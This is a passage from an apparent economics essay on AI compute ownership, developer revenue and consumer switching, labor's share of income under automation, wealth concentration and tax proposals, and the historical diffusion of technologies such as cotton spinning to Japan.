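Ownership of AI hardware is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, with Google owning the most. Stead and Hobbs's figure of more than two-thirds for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone looks too high, since it would leave Meta and Oracle with about 4 percent combined. Two-thirds may be right for cloud capacity in the United States, for which Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, gives a similar figure in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists*.

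OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that rent it to them. Anthropic has promised to pay at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Google's parent company, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (an S-1 is the document a company files before selling shares to the public). Google and SpaceXAI sell competing models, so Anthropic depends on rivals for its most important input.

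Some cloud companies have also taken stakes in the developers they supply. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust enforcement can deflate the AI bubble before the public pays* draws on a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission staff report that described how trading cloud capacity for equity ties promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud companies are best placed to profit in the long run because every developer needs more and more computing power.

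For now, much of the money goes to the chipmaker Nvidia. Its latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). That is more than four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic from July to September 2026, though Nvidia also sells to many other customers.

Developers are trying to depend less on cloud companies. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic has begun buying chips for data centers that other companies operate. Klein (2026) goes further in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, describing AI developers as turning into hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), but few companies can afford to do this.

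Revenue is less settled than hardware. The table compares revenue at the two largest independent developers. The first-quarter figures are calculated from Anthropic's half-year total and OpenAI's reported growth.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | 45% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 63% |
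| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 63% |

The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners. The table also leaves out Google, which doesn't depend on AI sales to pay for its research.

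Even so, Anthropic more than tripled its revenue in two quarters and overtook a rival. OpenAI then matched Anthropic's growth rate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and AI agents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third quarter to how its models compared in quality with rivals'. He says that users disliked several recent Claude models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he's right, revenue responds quickly to differences in quality, which helps whoever is ahead but makes a lead hard to keep.

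### How readily consumers switch

Card payments give the most detailed evidence on switching between AI providers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used American credit and debit card records from January 2021 to April 2026, covering 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions. The main analysis included only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to make it more likely that the records included their main card. This left 82 million consumers, according to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026).

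In April 2026, 2.9 percent of consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, with 2.4 percent paying OpenAI and 0.5 percent paying Anthropic. Nearly all subscribers had plans costing $30 a month or less.

The four companies kept between 20 and 45 percent of their paying customers for a year, with OpenAI at the top of the range. Netflix and Spotify keep close to 70 percent, according to IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). When OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users switching to that company or renewing rose by about 25 percent that month.

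Some people pay for two AI services at once. They might do so because the services work well together, in which case the companies compete less for the same money, or because they like AI enough to want both. Egan and colleagues separated these explanations by following the same people over time. They found that consumers differ much more in their taste for AI in general than in their taste for a particular provider. Having one service also makes a second less valuable, and this effect has grown as the models have improved.

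IT之家 gives their estimate of the price elasticity of demand as about −4.6, which means that a 1 percent price increase loses about 4.6 percent of subscribers. A company facing elasticity $\varepsilon$ earns the most when its price $p$ and the cost $c$ of serving one more customer satisfy

$$\frac{p-c}{p}=\frac{1}{|\varepsilon|}.$$

If the estimate describes what happens when one provider alone raises its price, the most profitable markup is about 22 percent of the price. On a $20 subscription, that leaves $4.35 to cover training, research and everything else.

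Egan and colleagues conclude that competition will hold prices down and let consumers keep much of the value, "absent a substantial increase in AI model quality differentiation". So far, frontier models have become more alike. In the argument for concentration, recursive self-improvement makes the models differ more, and consumers' readiness to switch, which now protects them, would then lead them to the developer with the best model. The card data are good evidence that providers have little hold over their customers today, but they don't show whether models will stay similar.

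Bank data from PNC may be consistent with the finding of low retention, even if retention is improving. CBS News reports that PNC found AI subscriptions "getting stickier", with an average length of seven months. If customers left at a constant rate and stayed seven months on average, only about 16 percent would still be subscribing after a year. The true share is probably higher, because the average counts subscriptions that are still running only up to the date it was calculated.

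By contrast, a study of app-store data, summarized by the University of Maryland's Smith School, found little sign that one leading AI assistant took users from another. The study followed seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and found that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category. The two findings can both be true, because downloading another free app costs nothing, while a second subscription costs another $20 a month. In a fast-growing market, a company can also lose customers to a rival and still gain more than it loses.

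### How much value users keep

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) ran online experiments to find the smallest payment American adults would accept to go without chatbots for a month. Anyone who gives up a chatbot also stops paying for it, so this payment measures consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *What is generative AI worth?*).

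The average user wanted $98 a month to give up AI in July 2025 and $124.50 a month in March 2026. Over the same period, the number of adult users in the United States grew from 98 million to 115 million. These figures imply that consumer surplus rose from $116 billion a year to $172 billion.

At their pace in the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would together collect roughly $17 billion a year from consumers worldwide, about a tenth of the surplus that American users alone receive. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of the year, and consumer sales brought in about 20 percent of Anthropic's.

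Someone might want to be paid $124.50 to give up all chatbots for a month, but only a dollar or two to switch from ChatGPT to Claude. A provider with close rivals can charge for little more than that dollar or two.

The surplus is unevenly spread, however. The median user wanted only $11.40 in March 2026, about an eleventh of the average, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. Competition may therefore be giving consumers as a group most of the value, even though the typical consumer doesn't get much.

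Companies can also earn money from users without raising prices. OpenAI's advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopoly that sells subscriptions and shows ads. Advertising can pay for useful service for people who would otherwise get none. But putting ads in a middle plan makes it a less attractive alternative to the ad-free plan, so the monopoly can charge its best customers more for the same service. A company with close rivals would have less room to do this because its subscribers could switch.

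### Business customers

Egan and colleagues' data exclude business contracts, and businesses now matter more to the leading developers than consumers do. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. At OpenAI, business revenue doubled in the third quarter while consumer revenue grew 20 percent, and each now makes up about half of the company's total revenue.

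Companies have more to consider than individuals when they switch AI models, since they may need to retrain staff, repeat security checks and rebuild software around a different model. Sellers of ordinary business software kept a median of 91 percent of their existing revenue in 2025, according to Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*. AI developers might keep a similar share, but they might not, because software that calls a model over the internet can often call a competitor's model instead, and a large customer can test several on its own tasks.

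Anthropic's accounts suggest that price competition for business customers is weaker than in the textbook case. Running models for customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Based on the growth rates Kahn reports, that figure was about 88 cents a year earlier. The earlier figure fits Korinek and Vipra's description of developers barely covering their running costs, but the recent one does not.

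Business customers may care more about quality, especially in programming, where a better model saves expensive working hours. A shortage of compute could have the same effect, because rivals without spare capacity can't win customers by cutting prices. The 15 cents may also leave out some of what Anthropic pays its cloud partners for selling its models. A quality advantage would support the third premise, but a margin that comes from a shortage should shrink as companies install more chips.

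Little of this margin became profit. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion, or 60 cents per dollar of revenue, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Its operating profit, before share-based pay and some other items, was $1.62 billion, or 10 percent of revenue. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone, more than its revenue. The companies seem to compete mainly by spending on research. Anthropic could keep much more of its revenue if it stopped this spending, but probably only until competitors caught up with its models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement in its prospectus as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it.

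Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice. The company has tried to move large customers to multi-year deals with minimum payments by offering lower prices. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, but had promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud services.

Google is trying to keep users by connecting its Gemini chatbot to their Gmail, photos, YouTube and search history, which it began doing in early 2026. A rival with an equally good model can't easily offer the same thing. If this kind of integration keeps customers from leaving, the market could concentrate even if competing models stay equally capable.

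### What a market bust would do

Because payments are fixed and sales are uncertain, a fall in demand or investment could cause trouble. Investors experienced some of this trouble in November 2026, when the Nasdaq stock index fell 10 percent in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler warns that a bust like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

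Railroad construction boomed and busted three times between 1869 and 1896, and spending peaked at nearly 5 percent of American GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Railroads consolidated after the financial panic of 1873, and three decades later seven financial groups held two-thirds of American track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. J.P. Morgan's syndicate had reorganized many of the bankrupt lines.

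AI developers have some of the same weaknesses. A developer that has promised to pay for years of computing power can't cut its costs quickly when sales fall, and a cloud company that already supplies it and owns part of it would be a natural buyer. A developer that loses money also depends on new investment. If investors stopped providing money, developers with large sales or a rich parent company could keep paying for research while others cut back. The reinvestment loop would then favor the leaders more than it does now.

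The best reply is that the largest companies might be in trouble themselves. They have done most of the spending, and Croucher cites forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could invest about $5.5 trillion by 2030. The European Central Bank found that most hyperscalers spent more cash in 2026 than their businesses brought in and were borrowing to cover the gap. Heavy debt would make it harder for them to buy their rivals.

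A bust could also transfer hardware to new owners. In *What will an AI crash look like?* (2026), the telecommunications analyst Vish Nandlall compares the AI boom with the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s, whose investors suffered huge losses. He suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy AI assets cheaply. New owners with low costs might then rent computing power to smaller developers for less than the original builders could have charged.

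Wheeler's argument seems stronger for developers than for hardware owners. Independent developers have the most uncertain revenue relative to their commitments, so a bust could leave fewer of them even if data center ownership became more widespread. Cheap hardware also might not help for as long as cheap fiber did, because chips become outdated within a few years.

Open-weight models would survive in any case. Princeton CITP is generally pessimistic about AI spreading its benefits as widely as earlier infrastructure did, but it suggests that these models could support new businesses after a bust. Open-weight models would still limit what surviving AI companies could charge, at least until frontier models became so much better that customers no longer saw open-weight ones as an alternative, and open-weight developers might not have the money to keep up.

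## Owners and workers when AI replaces labor

Competition among AI developers can pass most of the value of their models on to customers, but it doesn't determine how the gains are split between people who work and people who own capital, such as machines, buildings and shares. Running AI takes chips, data centers and electricity. A data center with many competitors still has to pay its investors the going return, or they would put their money elsewhere. If the economy comes to rely much more on this equipment and much less on people's work, owners receive a growing part of national income and the labor share, the part paid to people for their work, shrinks, even if no company earns a monopoly profit.

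### How output can rise while the labor share falls

The outcome depends on how easily firms can replace people with capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes one percent more expensive relative to capital. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models that use production functions of this kind:

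$$Y=\left(\tfrac12K^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \text{elasticity of substitution}=\frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose capital $K$ and labor $L$ both start at 100, and capital then grows ninefold while labor stays the same. Firms compete, so the wage equals the output that one more worker adds.

| Case | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
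| After, elasticity 0.5 | 180 | 1.62 | 90% |
| After, elasticity 2 | 400 | 1.00 | 25% |
| After, perfect substitutes | 500 | 0.50 | 10% |

With an elasticity below one, workers are the scarce input, and extra machines make them so valuable that their share of income rises. With an elasticity of 2, their share halves but their wage doubles. If machines can replace workers perfectly, output grows fivefold and the wage doesn't change.

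Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at one or less, which helps explain why labor's share of income stayed roughly constant for so long. They expect that share to fall toward zero if AI pushes the elasticity above one. The one narrow exception is an economy where machines can build more machines but labor still accounts for a fixed share of the value of consumer goods. Growth can then speed up without changing labor's share of income.

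Wages are harder to predict, and they can fall if something other than labor is scarce. Suppose land receives 5 percent of income, about the current share of all natural resources, and machines are perfect substitutes for people. The same ninefold increase in capital then lowers the wage by about 8 percent, because people and machines compete for the same land. If land received 20 percent, the wage would fall by 28 percent. Even a small difference between people and machines can prevent this fall. With land at 5 percent, wages in Trammell and Korinek's model keep rising in the long run unless the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 20.

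Wages can also fall if investors move money from tools that help workers to robots that operate without workers. If capital earns a third of the income in the part of the economy where people still work, wages fall unless the technology used there improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

Wages may also rise before they fall. While people are still needed for some tasks, automating the others moves workers into the remaining tasks and raises their pay. In a model by Korinek and Suh that the review describes, wages rise this way at first, then fall and stay low once machines can do every task. The fall depends on the details of the transition, and Trammell and Korinek say theory alone can't settle it.

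Competition among AI suppliers can hurt some workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which some workers build AI and AI replaces others. As AI improves, pay falls for workers it can replace, such as customer service staff. Pay for doctors and teachers rises in line with the economy, and pay for the engineers who build AI rises faster. A monopolist would charge more for AI and sell less of it, which would slow the fall in pay for replaceable workers but reduce total income. The model contains no capital, so these gains and losses are all among workers.

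### Why wealth might keep concentrating

A low labor share would matter less if everyone owned similar amounts of capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that ownership is already very unequal and that full automation would remove the forces that have kept it from becoming more unequal. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars, heavy taxes or wasteful heirs interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think this will probably be true in the future, even though it wasn't in the past.

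Trammell and Patel's first premise is that capital will become a true substitute for labor. In the past, when the rich accumulated more machines, each machine earned less and workers earned more, which limited how much this accumulation could increase inequality. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labor, at least in the United States. AI and robots that can do all work would remove this limit.

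The second premise is that few people own the capital that gains most. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, and the poorest half own 1 percent. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes little to an automated economy. Young AI companies have even fewer owners than public companies.

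The third premise is that wealth grows at different rates for different people. The rich tend to save a larger share of their income, and they earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that ordinary savers can't buy into. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

If a household earns a return $r$ on its wealth and saves a share $s$ of that return, the gap between two households changes according to

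$$\frac{W_1(t)}{W_2(t)}=\frac{W_1(0)}{W_2(0)}\left(\frac{1+s_1r_1}{1+s_2r_2}\right)^t.$$

Suppose two households each start with $100,000. The first earns 7 percent a year and reinvests all of it. The second earns 5 percent and reinvests either all or half of it.

| Wealth | First household | Second, reinvesting all | Second, reinvesting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
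| After 50 years | $2.9 million | $1.1 million | $344,000 |
| After 100 years | $86.8 million | $13.2 million | $1.2 million |

After a century, the difference in returns alone has made the first household 6.6 times as rich. The difference in saving raises that to 73 times.

Wages make household incomes more equal than household wealth. If both households reinvest everything, the first one's investment income after 50 years is 3.6 times the second's. If each also earns a wage that starts at $50,000 and grows 3 percent a year, the first household's total income is only about 1.5 times the second's. Full automation could remove this equalizing effect.

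The last premise is that nothing else will stop the process. People who start with little can now become rich by founding companies, but Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI does the work of entrepreneurs. Heirs also break up fortunes by wasting them, but trusts can prevent this. Without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the transition and saved the most afterwards, or to their heirs.

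### Objections and replies

Some economists doubt that human labor will stop being scarce. In a June 2026 episode of Patel's podcast, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, argued that customers often value having a person involved. Even if AI could do most of a doctor's tasks, for example, patients might still pay a lot for a human to deliver the diagnosis.

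In an experiment Imas described, people spending real money offered much more for a one-off art print by a person than for one by AI. When there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value, while the AI print's value didn't change. This suggests that people pay for a connection with the artist, though the experiment gives little evidence of how much of their income they would spend on such things.

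Trammell replied that an economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that once horses, yurts and yogurt were plentiful, people would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, new goods appeared and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Trammell expects the same to happen with AI but said it could go either way. Imas agreed that new automated goods could drive the labor share to zero if they appeared fast enough, and said nobody has the demand data to settle the question.

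Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that labor's share of income may fall far but doubts it will reach zero. Investors add capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and investors want a 3 percent return, each new machine has to earn 33 percent a year. If returns fall below that, investors stop adding capital, perhaps when it receives 70 or 80 percent of income.

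This is a good objection to the most extreme prediction, but income could become very concentrated well short of that extreme. If capital received 80 percent of income and its ownership were distributed like that of public stock, the richest 1 percent would get 43 percent of national income from capital alone. Rapid loss of value also isn't purely a cost to investors, since last year's chip is worth less partly because the same money now buys a better one.

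In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, the economist Branko Milanovic expects capital's share of income to rise but notes that new technology also ruins people who own the wrong capital. Such losses would change who is rich more than how unequal society is, unless they fall mostly on the largest fortunes.

Dividing an inheritance doesn't necessarily reduce inequality either. At 7 percent a year, a fortune grows 7.6-fold in 30 years, so each of two children can inherit almost four times what their parents started with. If poorer families also have two children, the division leaves the relative gap between their heirs and the rich family's heirs unchanged.

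In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz objects to assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. He sees no clear reason why people would still own the capital if AI can do everything better than they can, or why governments would respect property rights no matter how much someone owns. He also doubts that unequal wealth is bad in itself if everyone is rich, although he accepts that the very rich can turn their wealth into political power.

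He adds that a small tax could support everyone in such a world, which is consistent with the perfect-substitutes case in the production example. Capital earns 450 there, so a 10 percent tax would raise 45, nearly as much as all workers earned at the start. This assumes that the tax doesn't reduce the amount of capital and that the government can still collect it.

### What the labor share shows so far

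The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers in American nonfarm businesses received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest labor share since the series began in 1947. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts the share at 63.9 percent in early 2000.

A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy, was 49.6 percent in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

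Much of the decline in labor's share of income came too early for AI to have caused it. The share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech summarized in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) describes another sharp fall after the pandemic. S&P Global (2026) puts the average since the start of 2020 at 55.5 percent, compared with 61.7 percent in the 1990s.

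The labor share falls when productivity, or output per hour, grows faster than hourly pay after inflation, as the economist Jared Bernstein explains in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew 2.4 percent and hourly pay after inflation grew 0.7 percent. This 1.7-point gap lowers a labor share of about 53.6 percent by 0.9 percentage points.

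AI could have contributed to that difference, but the productivity figures don't yet show an unusual boom. Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 2.2 percent since 1947. Growth reached an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the latest quarter, but quarterly figures are volatile. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

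Economists disagree about what else caused the long decline in labor's share of output. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, earlier automation and changes in how businesses record income. Imas cited research finding that the labor share hasn't fallen at all when measured under the same accounting rules throughout.

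Employment data are also unclear. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes one study in which job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022. Another study found that unemployment rose less among workers in more exposed occupations. None of these accounts measures how much AI has contributed to the fall in the labor share.

### Taxes and wider ownership

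Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a global tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes. In the example of the two households that reinvest everything, an annual tax of about 1.9 percent on the first household's wealth would keep the gap from growing. If returns were 40 and 30 percent instead of 7 and 5, the tax would have to be about 7 percent.

Albrecht objects that workers could end up paying for a tax on capital income. Suppose savers insist on earning 5 percent after tax. If the government takes half of capital income, investments have to earn 10 percent before tax, so firms buy fewer machines and their workers produce less. International agreement wouldn't prevent this, because savers could spend their money instead of investing it.

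This objection is strongest while workers still need machines to be productive. In the production example with an elasticity of 2, reducing capital from 900 to 100 cuts the wage in half. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, the same reduction doesn't change the wage, though it still makes the economy smaller. A government could also use the tax revenue to compensate workers. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would slow growth, but think the tax would still be worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

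Each of the other main proposals also depends on a condition that might not hold.

| Proposal | What it needs to work |
|---|---|
| Tax large inheritances and add to small ones | Fortunes pass from one generation to the next, and trusts can't avoid the tax |
| Tax consumption | The rich eventually spend their wealth, and governments don't give them low-tax periods to spend it in |
| Tax land and natural resources | The revenue needed is no more than these resources earn, currently about 5 percent of income |
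| Open private investments to small savers | Ordinary households have savings to invest |
| Require the rich to spend a minimum each year | Tax authorities can tell spending from investment |

Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than other capital taxes, because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer. If AI greatly lengthened lives, though, there would be fewer inheritances to tax. A consumption tax could pay for generous benefits, but it would leave ownership as concentrated as before. Better investment options for small savers would reduce the difference in returns, but the 42 percent of Americans who own no stock would first need capital, perhaps through a grant at birth, and would have to keep it invested.

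Jackson and Kanik propose taxing the workers who gain most from AI to support the workers it replaces. The tax rate needed just to keep displaced workers as well off as before rises at first and later falls as the economy grows, while the rate needed for everyone to gain equally keeps rising. Early on, a tax on an AI monopolist's profits couldn't pay for this support by itself, because workers' losses grow faster than the profits.

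Capital taxes are harder to collect if owners can move their money. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors put all their new money in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5 percent return, or in less than a year at a 100 percent return. Robot factories also wouldn't need a local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere.

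A country that owns little of the world's AI capital has a different problem, because much of the income may be earned abroad, where it can't tax it. Suppose an insurance company in Kenya replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with an AI service that runs in Texas and belongs to American shareholders. If the service costs $3 million, the other $7 million stays with the insurer and its customers, and Kenya can tax it. If a monopolist charges $9 million, only $1 million stays in Kenya. Competition among AI suppliers would therefore help Kenya pay for support for the displaced workers, though it wouldn't save their jobs.

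Kenya could also tax the imported service, but part of that tax would fall on Kenyan customers. A public fund could bring home some of the profits by buying shares in foreign AI and chip companies. It would need money to invest before the shares became expensive, companies willing to sell to it, and foreign governments that continued to respect its ownership. A country without that money would depend on transfers from richer countries, which Trammell and Patel consider even less likely than a global capital tax.

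## How earlier technologies spread across countries and firms

A country like Kenya can have a new technology for decades and still gain little from it. Economic historians therefore measure both adoption lag and intensity of use. Adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology after it arrives, relative to the size of its economy. A country whose only telephone exchange is in its capital has adopted the telephone, but its intensity of use is low because most of its businesses still can't call each other.

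### Arrival and intensity of use

Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated arrival from intensity for 25 technologies, from cotton spindles to the internet, in 139 countries. They used the shape of each country's diffusion curve, which shows how much of a technology it uses over time. Use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens. In simplified form, after adjusting for national income, the curve is

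$$\log(\text{use}) = \text{intensity} + \text{trend} + b\,\ln(t-\tau-D),$$

where $t$ is the current year, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the adoption lag. A longer lag moves the curve to the right, and a lower intensity moves it down. If use is still climbing steeply in one country after it has flattened in others, the technology probably arrived there late. If use has flattened at a low level, intensity is low. The method can't date arrival when the records miss the early, steep part of the curve. Comin and Mestieri therefore kept only the 1,189 plausible and precise estimates from 1,841 combinations of country and technology.

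The lags in their data averaged 42 years and ranged from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet. The table gives typical values calculated from their trend lines, which compare 17 rich countries, mostly Western but including Japan, with the rest of the world.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
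| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1970 | 12 years | 16 years | 26% |

Poorer countries have almost caught up with richer ones in how soon they get new technologies, but have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. Individual technologies vary widely around this trend in use. Outside the West, a technology's year of invention explains only about a tenth of the variation in how intensively it is used.

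Both trends can hold because getting the first few units of a technology is much easier than using it throughout an economy. An importer can bring in a country's first trucks within months, but thousands of trucks need roads, fuel, mechanics, and banks willing to lend to buyers.

When growth is slow, a short delay in adopting technologies lowers a country's income much less than using them at low intensity. In Comin and Mestieri's model, income eventually grows 2 percent a year. If one country adopted every technology 42 years after another, the earlier adopter would be 2.3 times as rich. With a delay of about four years, it would be only 9 percent richer. If a country used every technology at 55 percent of the Western level, Western incomes would eventually be 2.4 times its own. At 26 percent, they would be 6.9 times its own. Incomes approach these ratios slowly because old technologies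 stay in use for generations.

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri's model reproduced about three-quarters of this widening from measured trends in how late countries adopted technologies and how intensively they used them. Adoption lags account for a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use accounts for the divergence in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why poorer countries used technologies less, so the result doesn't show that raising use alone would have closed the gap. Bad roads and scarce credit, for example, keep people from using trucks but also make a country poorer in other ways.

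Earlier work seems to suggest the opposite. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' use of a typical technology converges at about 4 percent a year, and that convergence is three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. The findings are compatible if poorer countries move closer to the leaders in each technology but level off further below them in the newer ones.

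*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) added solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile networks to the data. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap between advanced and developing economies in intensity of use is still wider for more recent inventions. The gap narrows with the year of invention for mobile networks, the only technologies in the sample invented later, and developing economies appear to use 4G 35 percent more intensively than advanced economies.

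Fink and colleagues see this as evidence that countries can skip a stage of development. But they measure the mobile networks by how many people live within range of a signal, including people without a phone, so the result is better evidence that the networks arrived than that people used them. In the same data, average intensity is only 43 percent for cellphones and 44 percent for the internet.

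### Why the Industrial Revolution stayed in a few countries

In 1911, more than a century after Britain mechanized cotton spinning, Britain and the United States still had 61 percent of the world's factory spindles, while all the countries on the periphery of the world economy together had 22 percent. Secrecy doesn't explain this well, because much of the necessary knowledge was in print. *The American Cotton Spinner*, an 1851 manual, describes how to run a mill, from the dimensions of the building to the maintenance of each machine.

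Most of the world couldn't read the languages that most technical books were written in. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, counted the technical books that library catalogs list in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of them were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

Translation was hard because many languages had no words for the new machines. To plan Japan's first cotton mill, its founder, Ishikawa Masatatsu, needed a book in English, which he couldn't read. Translators spent a year putting it into Dutch, a language he knew. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after a local lord hired him as a technical adviser.

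The Japanese government then set out to create the missing vocabulary. Its Institute of Barbarian Books published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one followed in 1871. For "telegraph", a government translator combined the Chinese characters for "electric" and "message" into *denshin*, which Japanese readers could easily remember. Private publishers had little reason to pay for such work, because anyone could paraphrase a finished translation and sell it. At least 74 percent of the technical translators whose careers Juhász and colleagues could trace worked for the government.

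Translators produced only 8 Western technical books in Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but by 1900 they had produced 608. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese, counting both translations and original works. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports from 1868 to 1883. Their share then rose to around 60 percent by 1896, and no other economy in the data made a comparable shift.

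To test whether the books helped cause this, Juhász and colleagues compared industries by how closely the wording of their English manuals matched summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals matched well, because the new machines were useful in textiles, while charcoal manuals matched poorly. If access to written knowledge mattered, industries with a close match should have grown faster in places where people could read about the new methods.

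That is what happened in Japan between 1880 and 1910. Industries that scored one standard deviation higher on the measure grew their exports 12 percentage points faster a year and their productivity 1.2 points faster. The effect appeared only after the surge in technical books. Regions where people spoke English, French, German or Italian showed a similar but smaller effect, and other regions showed none on average.

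This is good evidence that written knowledge mattered, but Japan was making other changes at the same time. Compulsory schooling began in 1872, and by 1890 about 91 percent of boys and 72 percent of girls were enrolled. The government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who could demonstrate skills that books don't convey. Children from the new schools were reaching working age as the translations multiplied, and they may have been most useful in the industries with the most new machinery. Juhász and colleagues describe access to technical knowledge as possibly necessary but not sufficient.

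Japan could afford this largely because of a land tax introduced in 1873. By 1884 the Japanese government collected about eight times as much tax per person as China's. Japan had almost no modern textile mills in 1870, but by 1910 its textile and weaving mills produced 96 and 98 percent as much output per unit of capital as Britain's, respectively. Chinese mills reached 79 and 66 percent.

### Ding's argument about great powers

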